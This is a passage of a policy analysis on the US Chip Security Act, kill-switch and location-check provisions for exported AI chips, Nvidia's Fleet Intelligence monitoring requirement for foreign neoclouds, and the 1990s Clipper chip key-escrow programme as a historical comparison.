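Supporters and critics have both claimed more than the bill's wording supports. Yuyuan Tantian described the bill as requiring remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies to similar claims by saying in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware.

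No version required remote disabling. The May 2025 text, which was in circulation when the CAC summoned Nvidia, came closest because it left open a route to a kill switch. It contemplated methods to "modify" a chip after a theft, which would include switching it off. The passage covered only illicitly acquired chips, and Commerce would first have had to study such methods. If Commerce found them appropriate, which the text left it free to do, it had to require them.

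Supporters rely on a clause in the later drafts. Under the June 2026 text, the section may not be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only within an approved area. The August 2025 draft has nearly the same clause, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes it as part of the bill. The version the committee passed in March 2026 very probably contains it too.

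This clause means that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one either. A prohibition would read "the Secretary may not require", the form Congress uses to take a power away. The CAIS Action Fund's own quotation, that the bill may not be "construed as requiring" such mechanisms, supports only the claim that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require them.

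A separate clause in the June text would also let Commerce keep its other enforcement powers. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences. It is unclear whether existing law would let it require a kill switch as one of those conditions, and the Chip Security Act would not settle that question. The restrictions on Commerce also do not apply to Nvidia, which could add a shutdown function voluntarily.

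Foster's plan for time-limited operating licences went further than anything in these texts. It would require a Chinese company that had bought its chips legally to get regular permission to keep using them. The bill he co-led did not include the plan. Its closest provision was the study of ways to modify chips acquired illicitly, which was dropped three months later.

The June text could still be read to allow a kill-switch requirement. It requires a later study to examine any method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and Commerce may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. Nvidia's lawyers would argue that these cannot include a kill switch, because Congress named it as something the Act does not direct. The government's lawyers could answer that the Act permits what it does not direct, and a foreign buyer has no reason to assume that Nvidia would win.

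### The defence bill in December 2026

Sponsors of chip bills like to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate leaders were preparing a package of amendments that would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of AI chips, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make them.

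By mid-November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China. A Reuters story in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), reported that lawmakers' new urgency followed allegations involving Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that the whole package was expected to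 be released as early as that week.

As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law. Its terms could still differ from Huizenga's June amendment. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that exporters would still have a choice of methods. President Trump would also have to accept the package, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have no choice but to bargain. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

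The other bills in the package may matter more to Chinese buyers. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Chinese companies would have to accept location checks on the chips still permitted, mainly the H200, which Nvidia had stopped shipping in November.

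### What supporters hope to gain

The main argument for the bill is that smuggling is common and hard to detect. *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* cites Justice Department cases that involve billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In one, which the department announced in December 2025, a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

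Criminal cases show that investigators can catch smugglers without location checks, but often only after the chips are gone. With location checks, they could learn sooner that a batch had moved. The checks would be less useful against smugglers who kept the chips offline, and they would not cover chips sold before the law took effect unless Nvidia and the chips' owners installed them later.

Supporters also expect the checks to make more exports possible. If BIS could confirm that chips had stayed in, say, the United Arab Emirates, it might approve larger shipments there. Members of Congress wrote this expectation into the May 2025 bill, and every version calls for recommendations from Commerce on relaxing export rules for chips with security mechanisms, though these are only recommendations. The August 2025 draft mentioned faster licensing as an incentive for better mechanisms, but the June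 2026 text mentions incentives without specifying them.

BIS has already made a similar bargain with some data-centre operators. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, describes a BIS authorisation for approved foreign data centres. Holders must be able to verify that their chips have not left the country, and BIS listed timed signals as one possible method. The proposal would extend this approach to keep foreign markets open to American companies. It excludes China and Russia, citing too high a risk that they would defeat the security measures.

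The buyers who would gain most from a location check are in countries where Washington worries about smuggling but still wants to sell chips. A data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf might welcome a check if it would otherwise get fewer chips. A Chinese company would give Washington the same information without being promised easier access to chips in return.

The Trump administration had proposed location checks before Congress acted on them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Commerce Department and two White House offices to explore them with industry. The plan did not set a deadline, make the features compulsory or propose remote disabling. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the Chip Security Act would advance the plan by putting location verification into effect. The bill would go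 well beyond the plan's recommendation for research by making location verification a legal duty.

Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported in June that a group of firms specialising in tracking sensitive shipments had also backed the bill. These firms know the technology, but they might also expect to sell more of it if the bill passes.

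### Objections from chipmakers and security specialists

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). As the title indicates, Foster disputes that the checks may be infeasible. The bill's wording also addresses part of the objection, since audits are an old technique and Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment.

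The more serious criticism is that the checks are "untested." Engineers have shown that they can time a chip's reply, but nobody has run such checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have reasons to cheat. At that scale, even a low rate of false alarms would cause serious trouble. If 500,000 chips were each checked once a week and one check in 100 failed by mistake, honest owners would have to explain 5,000 failures every week. At one in 10,000 there would be 50, which BIS could manage. The June text allows time to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report it, but sets no acceptable error rate.

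Security specialists worry that the location checks would introduce security weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes that objection to the 2025 bill. To answer a distant server, a chip or its host computer has to run code that accepts messages from outside, and a mistake in that code could let an intruder in. An attacker who broke into the checking servers might also learn where a company keeps its chips. The record Commerce could choose to keep of every chip's location and user would be an even better target, since it would amount to a map of AI data centres outside the United States.

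The bill's sponsors have partly addressed this. Under its clause on kill switches, the June text cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The August 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer version allows some loss of security. The June text requires Commerce to analyse whether a mechanism might introduce new vulnerabilities, but only in the study of enhanced mechanisms, which is due a year after the basic checks take effect. For the basic checks, it calls for Commerce to consult security experts and follow best practice.

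These dangers depend largely on the method. An inspector who counts servers adds no code to them. A program on the host computer that requests a signed reply from the GPU is easier to examine and remove than new firmware inside the GPU. The June text does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first checks would probably run on chips that Nvidia already makes. That would keep the cost down but make the checks easier for smugglers to defeat.

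Opponents also fear that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. The law would not apply to chips in the United States, so a customer in Germany or India would have to accept a check that its American competitors would not face. An export law can hardly avoid this difference, but it would help any rival supplier that offered chips without the check. The June text accounts for this risk by requiring Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and by allowing waivers. It also calls for flexibility in countries whose privacy laws restrict data transfers.

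There is little direct evidence so far on how many customers would leave. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three bills in July 2026. In remarks reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), its spokesperson, Liu Chang, objected to supply chain disruption and the blocking of Chinese companies but did not mention tracking or backdoors. He was responding to two sales restrictions as well as a tracking rule, so the omission does not show that Chinese officials had stopped worrying about location checks, though it does suggest that losing the chips was the more pressing complaint.

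### From a location check to an off switch

A buyer who accepts a disclosed location check might reasonably ask what the US government will want next. The check would give the chip's supplier a reliable way to identify each chip, regular contact with it and a list of where the chips are, all of which a licensing system also needs. A later firmware update might add the missing part, an instruction for the chip to stop working when the check fails.

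But Nvidia controls the chip's firmware whether or not Congress requires a location check. If a buyer thinks the company would sign a hostile update on Washington's orders, the danger already exists. An audit would not increase it, and a check that ran on the host computer would increase it only slightly. A check would increase it most if it required the buyer to install new firmware regularly or keep the chip connected, because refusing updates and keeping the chip offline are two of the buyer's best defences.

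American officials' conduct also affects whether buyers believe them. In August 2025, two weeks after the CAC's summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. Its sources said officials used them only on selected shipments they were investigating for possible diversion to China. Some of the devices were in the packaging, and others were reportedly inside the servers.

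These devices were separate from the chips, a buyer could find and remove them, and nobody reported that they could affect how a chip ran. Still, a tracker hidden inside a server is closer to a backdoor than anything in the Chip Security Act, because the buyer does not know about it. Police have good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but a foreign buyer who reads that officials hide trackers in servers will trust them less when they say that a published check is the only one.

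In May 2025 the sponsors of the Chip Security Act wanted Commerce to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, and one of them openly favoured licences to operate. A Chinese official who read those proposals that summer had grounds to fear that tracking might lead to remote disabling. Over the next 13 months, however, the sponsors dropped the study, accepted audits in place of signals and said they did not intend to mandate a kill switch. Congress would have had little reason to move in that direction if it had been using location checks as a first step towards an off switch.

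Those changes make a forced shutdown less likely but don't rule it out, and whether a buyer should accept the remaining risk depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a location check raises a buyer's estimate of the chance of a shutdown from 3% to 4%. The private laboratory in the earlier example, which should buy below 10%, would still buy the chips. The state agency, whose threshold is 1%, would have refused them even without the check.

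Congress could lower the estimate by barring Commerce from requiring remote disabling under this or any other law. Officials could not then add the requirement by regulation, and a later Congress would have to repeal the ban in public. The sponsors may have omitted such a ban to keep the option of disabling smuggled chips, or because industry accepted the softer clause. A ban would not prevent a secret order or a decision by Nvidia itself. But it would give foreign customers a firmer assurance than the present wording, which does not oblige the Secretary of Commerce to demand a kill switch but still allows the Secretary to try to require one.

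## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to condition of purchase

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips in their data centres. Nvidia described the software as a secure tool with which customers can verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It had introduced the same software a year earlier as an optional aid to running a data centre. Nvidia demanded location checks from these foreign customers before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks.

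Political pressure probably explains the timing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), in the trade publication CRN, reported that Nvidia's board had brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive a week earlier, 11 days after he resigned. ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) noted that Huang was due to begin appearing before Congress the next day.

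Nvidia also said it would apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide. A Chinese company already needed an American licence to buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May and dated it to November 2023. But a company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on someone else's. BIS issued the new rules in November 2026 to stop companies from evading its controls through data centres in third countries. As Martin reports, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Neoclouds in those countries now need BIS's permission as well as Nvidia's software.

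### From uptime to export audits

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". On its product page, Nvidia called the service GPU Health. Operators would use it to find overheating or faulty GPUs, track power use and check that their machines had consistent settings. The announcement did not mention smuggling or export controls, but it did state that Nvidia's GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

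Reuters reported that the service would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's summary. This function matters for export control, but Nvidia's announcement did not mention it. It does not contradict the denial of hardware tracking, since it is in software that the customer installs.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether location checks were feasible, but Nvidia had already announced software that could estimate a chip's location. Newsroom America reported Foster's statement that Nvidia had also told him privately that such tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to his account. The association may have meant the harder task of catching owners who cheat, and Foster's account does not show whether Nvidia had called that feasible too.

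Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and it was free. Two neoclouds had tested it early: the American company Lambda, and IREN, which began in Australia and built its data centres in North America. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the software for giving early warning of failures.

Later versions of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* added features that suit an outside auditor. According to the release notes, version 1.4 extends support to older GPUs such as the A100, and version 1.5 lets a customer request an inventory report that Nvidia has digitally signed. An operator does not need that signature to manage its own machines, but it may need one to convince an outsider that its inventory is accurate.

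The software also became less optional for some customers before or around the time it became compulsory for all foreign neoclouds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying another outlet's report, describes a rule that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A company could refuse to join and still buy chips, though perhaps on worse terms.

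### What the software collects and who receives it

The customer installs a program, or agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, memory errors and workload, and the condition of the connections between them. It also records details of the server, including its operating system, driver versions, network interfaces and identification numbers. Nvidia says the agent collects only this kind of machine data, which would exclude the models and files customers keep on the server.

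The agent sends this information to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. The service keeps it for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users and plans to use it to predict failures.

This flow does not include BIS. Nvidia's wording implies that customers produce a report when BIS audits them, and Nvidia has not said whether it would also send data to BIS directly. Foreign customers should assume that Nvidia could, because American authorities can demand records from an American company.

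Location is only a small part of what a neocloud discloses. It also shares readings such as power draw, which can reveal when somebody is training a model. The neocloud's tenants, the companies that rent its machines, may care about this more than the neocloud does. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German article on the requirement, covers what data the service collects and what tenants should clarify. A tenant might reasonably ask whether Nvidia can distinguish that tenant's use of the machines from other tenants' use.

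### What an auditor could learn

Identity checks work best on Nvidia's newer chips. On a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU, the agent requests a signed attestation report every day, or whenever the operator asks, and an Nvidia service returns a pass or fail.

| GPU generation | Examples | Monitoring | Signed attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | A100, L40 | Yes | No |
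| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence would not attest the H20, the model that started the dispute with China, or the H200 that followed it. Both are Hopper chips, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation in Fleet Intelligence to Blackwell and newer GPUs, on machines that are not running in confidential-computing mode. Hopper chips can sign attestation reports for confidential computing, but the Fleet Intelligence inventory identifies them only by what the server's software reports, without the chip's signature.

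The location record has a similar weakness. Operators group their machines into "compute zones", which represent a region or data centre, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* guide. The customer's agent supplies the zone when it enrols, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, which does not mention timed signals. An auditor who saw only the zone would therefore be relying on a label the customer chose. The delay measurement that Reuters described would give independent evidence, though Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

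Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has enrolled 1,000 GPUs and secretly sends 200 of them to Shenzhen. If it switches off the agents on those servers first, the dashboard will show when each one last made contact. If it deletes the servers from the inventory, they will still appear in the report, which Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page says includes the time of removal. An auditor would see 200 GPUs disappear and could ask to inspect them.

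The agent's code is public, so the neocloud could instead alter it to send plausible readings for Hopper GPUs that are no longer there. This would be much harder with Blackwell GPUs, because the altered agent could not produce their signatures. It would have to forward each request to the real chips in Shenzhen and send back their answers. Forwarding would take extra time, so the delay measurement might reveal the fraud, but the signature would not.

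A third possibility is that the neocloud never enrols the 200 GPUs. The inventory would then look complete, and an auditor could find the gap only by comparing the inventory with Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia's signature on the report would not help, because it shows only that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia signed it.

Fleet Intelligence is therefore most useful for finding discrepancies that people then investigate. Nvidia has said it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that the software isn't enough on its own.

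### Whether the software can change or stop a chip

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and says it makes no changes to the server's configuration. At the launch in December 2025, the company also said neither it nor any remote actor could disable its GPUs. "There is no kill switch," it told Reuters, as Wccftech reported. Tom's Hardware inferred from this that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled chips even if the software located them.

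A buyer can check part of this because the source code of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* is public under the Apache 2.0 licence. Customers can read the code, build the agent from it and save sample output to see what it would send. This makes the agent far more open than the GPU's firmware. But the installation guide also requires Nvidia's data-centre management software, in a package whose name includes the word "proprietary", and customers cannot inspect the service that receives the data.

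The release notes also mention an "out-of-band" collector, which normally means one that monitors a server through its management controller. That controller can also cut the server's power. The fix described in the notes concerns health readings, and nothing in them suggests that the collector can send a power-off command. A cautious operator would still give the collector a read-only account on the controller.

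The customer installs the agent with administrator rights, so only the agent's code, not any barrier in the server, keeps it harmless. A later version could in principle do more, but the customer has to install each new version itself and can examine the changes first. The software also works with drivers from version 510 onwards, which Nvidia released in 2022, so enrolling does not force a customer to install the latest driver or the firmware that comes with it.

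A buyer who fears remote control can cut its servers off from outside networks, but joining weakens that defence because an enrolled server has to reach Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Usage* guide describes an offline mode that saves readings to files, and a command that removes the server's credentials and ends its reporting to Nvidia. Customers were free to use either while the service was voluntary, but Nvidia has not said whether a neocloud that did so would still meet the requirement.

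Fleet Intelligence now fits Nvidia's earlier argument less well. In August 2025 the company denied that any secret backdoor could be "good" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), but defended monitoring tools that users knowingly accept. Fleet Intelligence is still not secret, and the customer still installs it, but a foreign neocloud's consent is less voluntary because it may lose its supply of chips if it refuses.

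### What Nvidia left open

Nvidia's announcement does not give a start date or list the GPU models that the requirement covers. A neocloud with thousands of H100s from 2023 cannot tell whether it must enrol them or only the chips it buys from now on. A rule limited to new purchases would apply mostly to chips that support attestation, but if the rule covers everything, many of the enrolled chips would have no signed identity.

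"Non-US" could refer to a company's headquarters or to the location of its data centres. If it refers to headquarters, a Canadian company would have to enrol its servers in Texas, but an American company would not have to enrol its servers in Malaysia, which are the ones BIS worries about. The announcement also leaves out foreign companies that run chips for their own use and does not mention large general-purpose cloud providers. A smuggler could try to buy through either kind of company.

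Nvidia did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refuses. It could stop selling to the neocloud, withdraw its partner status or move it to the back of the queue for new chips. It could also treat the refusal as a warning sign and tell BIS. Nvidia says it could not disable the chips the neocloud already has, so Fleet Intelligence is not an enforceable limit and relies on the customer needing more chips from Nvidia.

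How Nvidia treats errors therefore matters. A server might stop reporting because the operator has shipped it to China, or because its network card has failed. If Nvidia only asked for an explanation, the operator could explain a failed card in a few emails. If Nvidia suspended deliveries until it was satisfied, a false alarm could delay a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How buyers responded

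The clearest response came from International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with customers in Malaysia, where it set up its Asia-Pacific hub. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, told Martin that if adopting Fleet Intelligence helped the company's customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

Rudometkin was less happy about the BIS rules. Customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, which he called time-consuming, and he could not yet say whether it would slow business. He supported safeguards against "bad players" but feared that the rules might end up "vilifying an entire region". He did not object to the software collecting data or raise the possibility of a kill switch, but he sells the servers, and the companies that run them would be the ones sending data to Nvidia.

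His reasoning probably applies to many buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. They need licences for new chips, and a record of where their existing chips are might help them get one. A neocloud in the Gulf could reason the same way if Washington rewarded checks with larger shipments. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has promised this in return for using Fleet Intelligence, so Rudometkin's argument is still conditional.

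Buyers in India and Europe have less to gain. The BIS rules name five countries where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion, and neither India nor any European country is among them, but neoclouds there would still have to install the software. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) described the change as something Nvidia was imposing on foreign neoclouds. European neoclouds also sell to customers who want to keep data away from American companies, and a daily connection to Nvidia's cloud is awkward to explain to them, even if it carries only machine data.

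Taken literally, the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States would make Chinese neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence for any chips Nvidia sold them. That would be very close to the "tracking and location" that the CAC complained of in July 2025, except that Nvidia has disclosed it. The conflict may not arise soon, because Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China two weeks before the announcement. If sales resumed, Chinese officials would have to decide whether their companies could regularly send data on the chips to an American supplier, and Nvidia might have to choose between exempting Chinese buyers and losing the market.

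### Trust or a lack of alternatives

A neocloud that installs the software may believe Nvidia's assurances about it, or it may distrust Nvidia but be unable to get comparable chips elsewhere. In the earlier model, a buyer complies only if the chips' advantage exceeds the expected loss from outside control plus the loss from the disclosure. Compliance therefore doesn't show how likely the buyer thinks misuse of that control is.

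The period when the software was optional offers better evidence. Nvidia said on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about as many as one leading AI developer might use, and fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud service. Most owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had evidently not joined. Distrust is only one possible reason, since the software had been generally available for six months and large operators often have their own monitoring systems. Some of the 100,000 may also belong to companies that joined to become official partners.

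Lambda's use of the software shows that at least one neocloud found it valuable without being required to install it. But Lambda is an American company with little reason to fear that the US government will use its chips against it, so its choice is weak evidence of how a buyer in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia would respond.

Once the requirement takes effect, behaviour around its edges will be more informative than compliance itself.

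| What to watch | If buyers trust Nvidia | If they lack alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside the requirement | They enrol many of these too | They enrol only what they must |
| Optional readings and data retention | They mostly keep the default settings | They send less and keep it for a shorter time |
| Work for sensitive clients | It stays on enrolled machines | They move it to other hardware |
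| A comparable chip without the check | They switch only for a better price or performance | They switch even if it costs somewhat more |

A neocloud with 20,000 GPUs might be required to enrol only 8,000 of them. If it enrols all 20,000, it probably finds the service useful and sees little danger in it. If it enrols exactly 8,000 and turns off every reading it can, it is accepting the software only because the purchase requires it. Cost could make this comparison less clear, because a company that already pays for another monitoring system has no reason to run two.

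Buyers' choice of supplier would reveal the most about their distrust. If European neoclouds paid 10% more for equally good chips from a supplier that did not require location checks, avoiding those checks would be worth at least that much to them. Such a comparison is hard to make for now, because Nvidia's US rivals face the same export rules and may adopt similar checks, while Huawei has trailed Nvidia in performance and output. Many buyers also have years of software written for CUDA, and the cost of rewriting it could keep them with Nvidia even if they strongly disliked the monitoring.

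## The Clipper chip and government-held keys in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s the American telephone company AT&T sold two kinds of device for encrypting phone calls, one with the Clipper chip and one without. The US government held that chip's keys. Buyers of AI chips rarely have such a clear choice between similar products with and without outside control.

In 1992 AT&T announced a small box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, a published American standard. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, called Clipper, and the government promised to buy a large number of the boxes if AT&T adopted it. In February 1993 the FBI's director sent the White House a plan to buy 9,000 of the boxes for about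 $9 million, probably with money confiscated from criminals (Sessions, 1993, *Clipper Encryption*). The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993.

### How a warrant was meant to open a call

Both callers needed a device with a Clipper chip. The two devices first set up a session key, an 80-bit number for that call only. The chips then used this key to scramble and unscramble the speech with Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm.

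Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, explains that the block held the chip's serial number, a checksum and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's own key. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" shared by all Clipper chips.

The government kept a copy of each chip's own key in two parts, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other at the Treasury. Each part was as long as the key. The key had a 1 wherever the bits of the two parts differed and a 0 wherever they matched. If NIST's part began 0110 and the Treasury's began 1101, the key began 1011. Either part alone could belong to any possible key, so someone who stole only one would learn nothing about the key.

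Police with a court order would run the tapped call through a decoder, which used the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would send that number to both agencies with proof of their legal authority, and a government lawyer would have to confirm the wiretap. Officers from the agencies would then bring the two parts of the chip's key on disks. The decoder would combine them, use the key to recover the session key, and decrypt both sides of the conversation. The police would have to erase the chip's key when their legal authority ran out.

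The owner of a Clipper chip could not change its key. NIST explained in its *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) that a user who could change the key might block the government's access.

These safeguards gave foreigners much less protection. Both agencies belonged to the US government, so splitting the keys between them guarded against a dishonest official but not against a decision by the government itself. Present proposals to divide control of AI chips have to solve the same problem. The NSA also expected some access to the keys. It told the National Research Council, which reviewed the programme in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), that it would use them only against "legitimate foreign intelligence targets", which could include foreign ministries.

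In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, published a paper describing a flaw in the access field that could let a user encrypt calls while preventing the government from decrypting them. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not expose users' calls and that anyone trying to avoid police surveillance would find it simpler to use a different device.

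### Who bought the devices

By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of the boxes across four versions, with and without Clipper, according to the National Research Council. The Clipper-only version sold mainly to US government customers. If the government bought all 9,000 boxes it had planned to, it accounted for 60% to 90% of total sales, and everyone else bought at most 6,000.

Even the government seems to have had little use for the devices. Blaze (2008) writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

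Some private buyers may not have known that their devices contained the Clipper chip. AT&T did not hide its use of Clipper, but it did not feature the chip in its product literature. *Response to NAS Crypto Questions* (Shostack, 1994) describes a pair of the devices shown at a hackers' conference. Their documentation did not mention Clipper, but it disclaimed responsibility if the government tapped the owner's phone.

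The US military was a more willing customer for the same system of government-held keys, because it had no reason to fear the government holding its keys. The NSA invited bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards, which plugged into a computer and encrypted its data, for a Defense Department messaging network.

Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 80% opposed Clipper after the pollsters told them about it. Two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps. The poll measured political opinion rather than demand, since few respondents would have bought any phone encryption device.

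In the public consultation, NIST received 298 comments from industry organisations and individuals, and nearly all opposed the plan (*Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)*, 1994). But 225 of them came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group campaigning against Clipper, so the commenters were not a random sample of likely customers.

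### What Americans expected foreign customers to do

The evidence about foreign buyers consists mostly of American forecasts. Senator Patrick Leahy (1994) doubted that US companies would find any foreign buyers for encryption if the US government held the keys. Eight industry organisations told NIST that the standard would make American hardware and software companies less competitive abroad. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to use Clipper for secure communications because the United States had announced its access to the keys.

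NIST itself expected a narrow market for the Clipper chip among foreign governments. It told the Senate that the most likely customers were countries that lacked the technical skill to develop their own encryption and did not see the United States as a primary threat.

The US government tried to use export controls to make Clipper more attractive. It tightly restricted sales of strong encryption abroad but allowed most foreign customers to buy Clipper products after an initial review. AT&T also had an exportable version without Clipper, but its cipher used a 40-bit key, and Blaze had heard that it was "embarrassingly" weak even for that length. Clipper's 80-bit key had about a trillion times as many possible values. AT&T's foreign customers could therefore choose either weak encryption or strong encryption that the US government could decrypt. This is rather like choosing between a slowed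 chip such as the H20 and a faster one under outside control. The sales total does not separate foreign buyers, so it cannot show which they preferred.

Buyers could also choose foreign encryption products. In testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Jerry Berman cited a survey of more than 260 such products, over 80 of them stronger than anything American companies could export (*EFF's Jerry Berman testimony*, 1994). However, a government study found that some foreign software did not give the protection advertised (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software*, 1996).

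### Why the programme ended

Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to the Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The government had hoped it would become the usual way to encrypt American phone calls, but too few people bought it.

Price helps to explain why AT&T sold so few of the devices. They cost more than $1,000 each, and a buyer could make secure calls only to someone else who had one. Stephen Walker (1994), president of a computer security company, told the Senate that very few people would want such a device even at $50. But price does not explain why private customers would prefer one version to another. A programmed Clipper chip cost only $26, and AT&T had told the FBI that the box would cost about $1,000 with either DES or Clipper.

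Walker also worked out how seldom the police would benefit. He assumed that America had 500 million phones, that the police tapped 5,000 a year, and that the people they tapped were as likely as anyone else to own a Clipper device. If 250,000 phones had one, the police would come across 2.5 of them a year. Actual sales were at most 15,000, which on the same assumptions gives

5,000 × 15,000 / 500,000,000 = 0.15 a year,

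or one Clipper phone every six or seven years. NIST expected the key system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

In the consultation, more industry organisations objected to the algorithm's secrecy than expressed distrust of the government as a key holder. Of the 22 that commented, fifteen objected to the secrecy, ten were concerned about individual rights, and only one said that the government could not be trusted to run the system. Several independent experts with security clearances had examined the algorithm, Skipjack, and found no shortcut for breaking it, but other specialists could not check their work.

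NIST kept the algorithm secret because, if the NSA had published it, anyone could have built a compatible device without the access field. But secrecy also meant that Clipper had to be a tamper-resistant chip, just as ordinary computers were becoming able to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost. Blaze thinks the market would never have accepted such a chip, even if the government had solved the problems of trust.

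One free alternative was PGP, a program people could download from the internet to encrypt their messages, though it did not directly replace a telephone device. Customers who wanted such a device without government-held keys could order an AT&T model that did not use Clipper. Walker noted that AT&T had introduced one in August 1993, while it was still waiting for Clipper chips to arrive.

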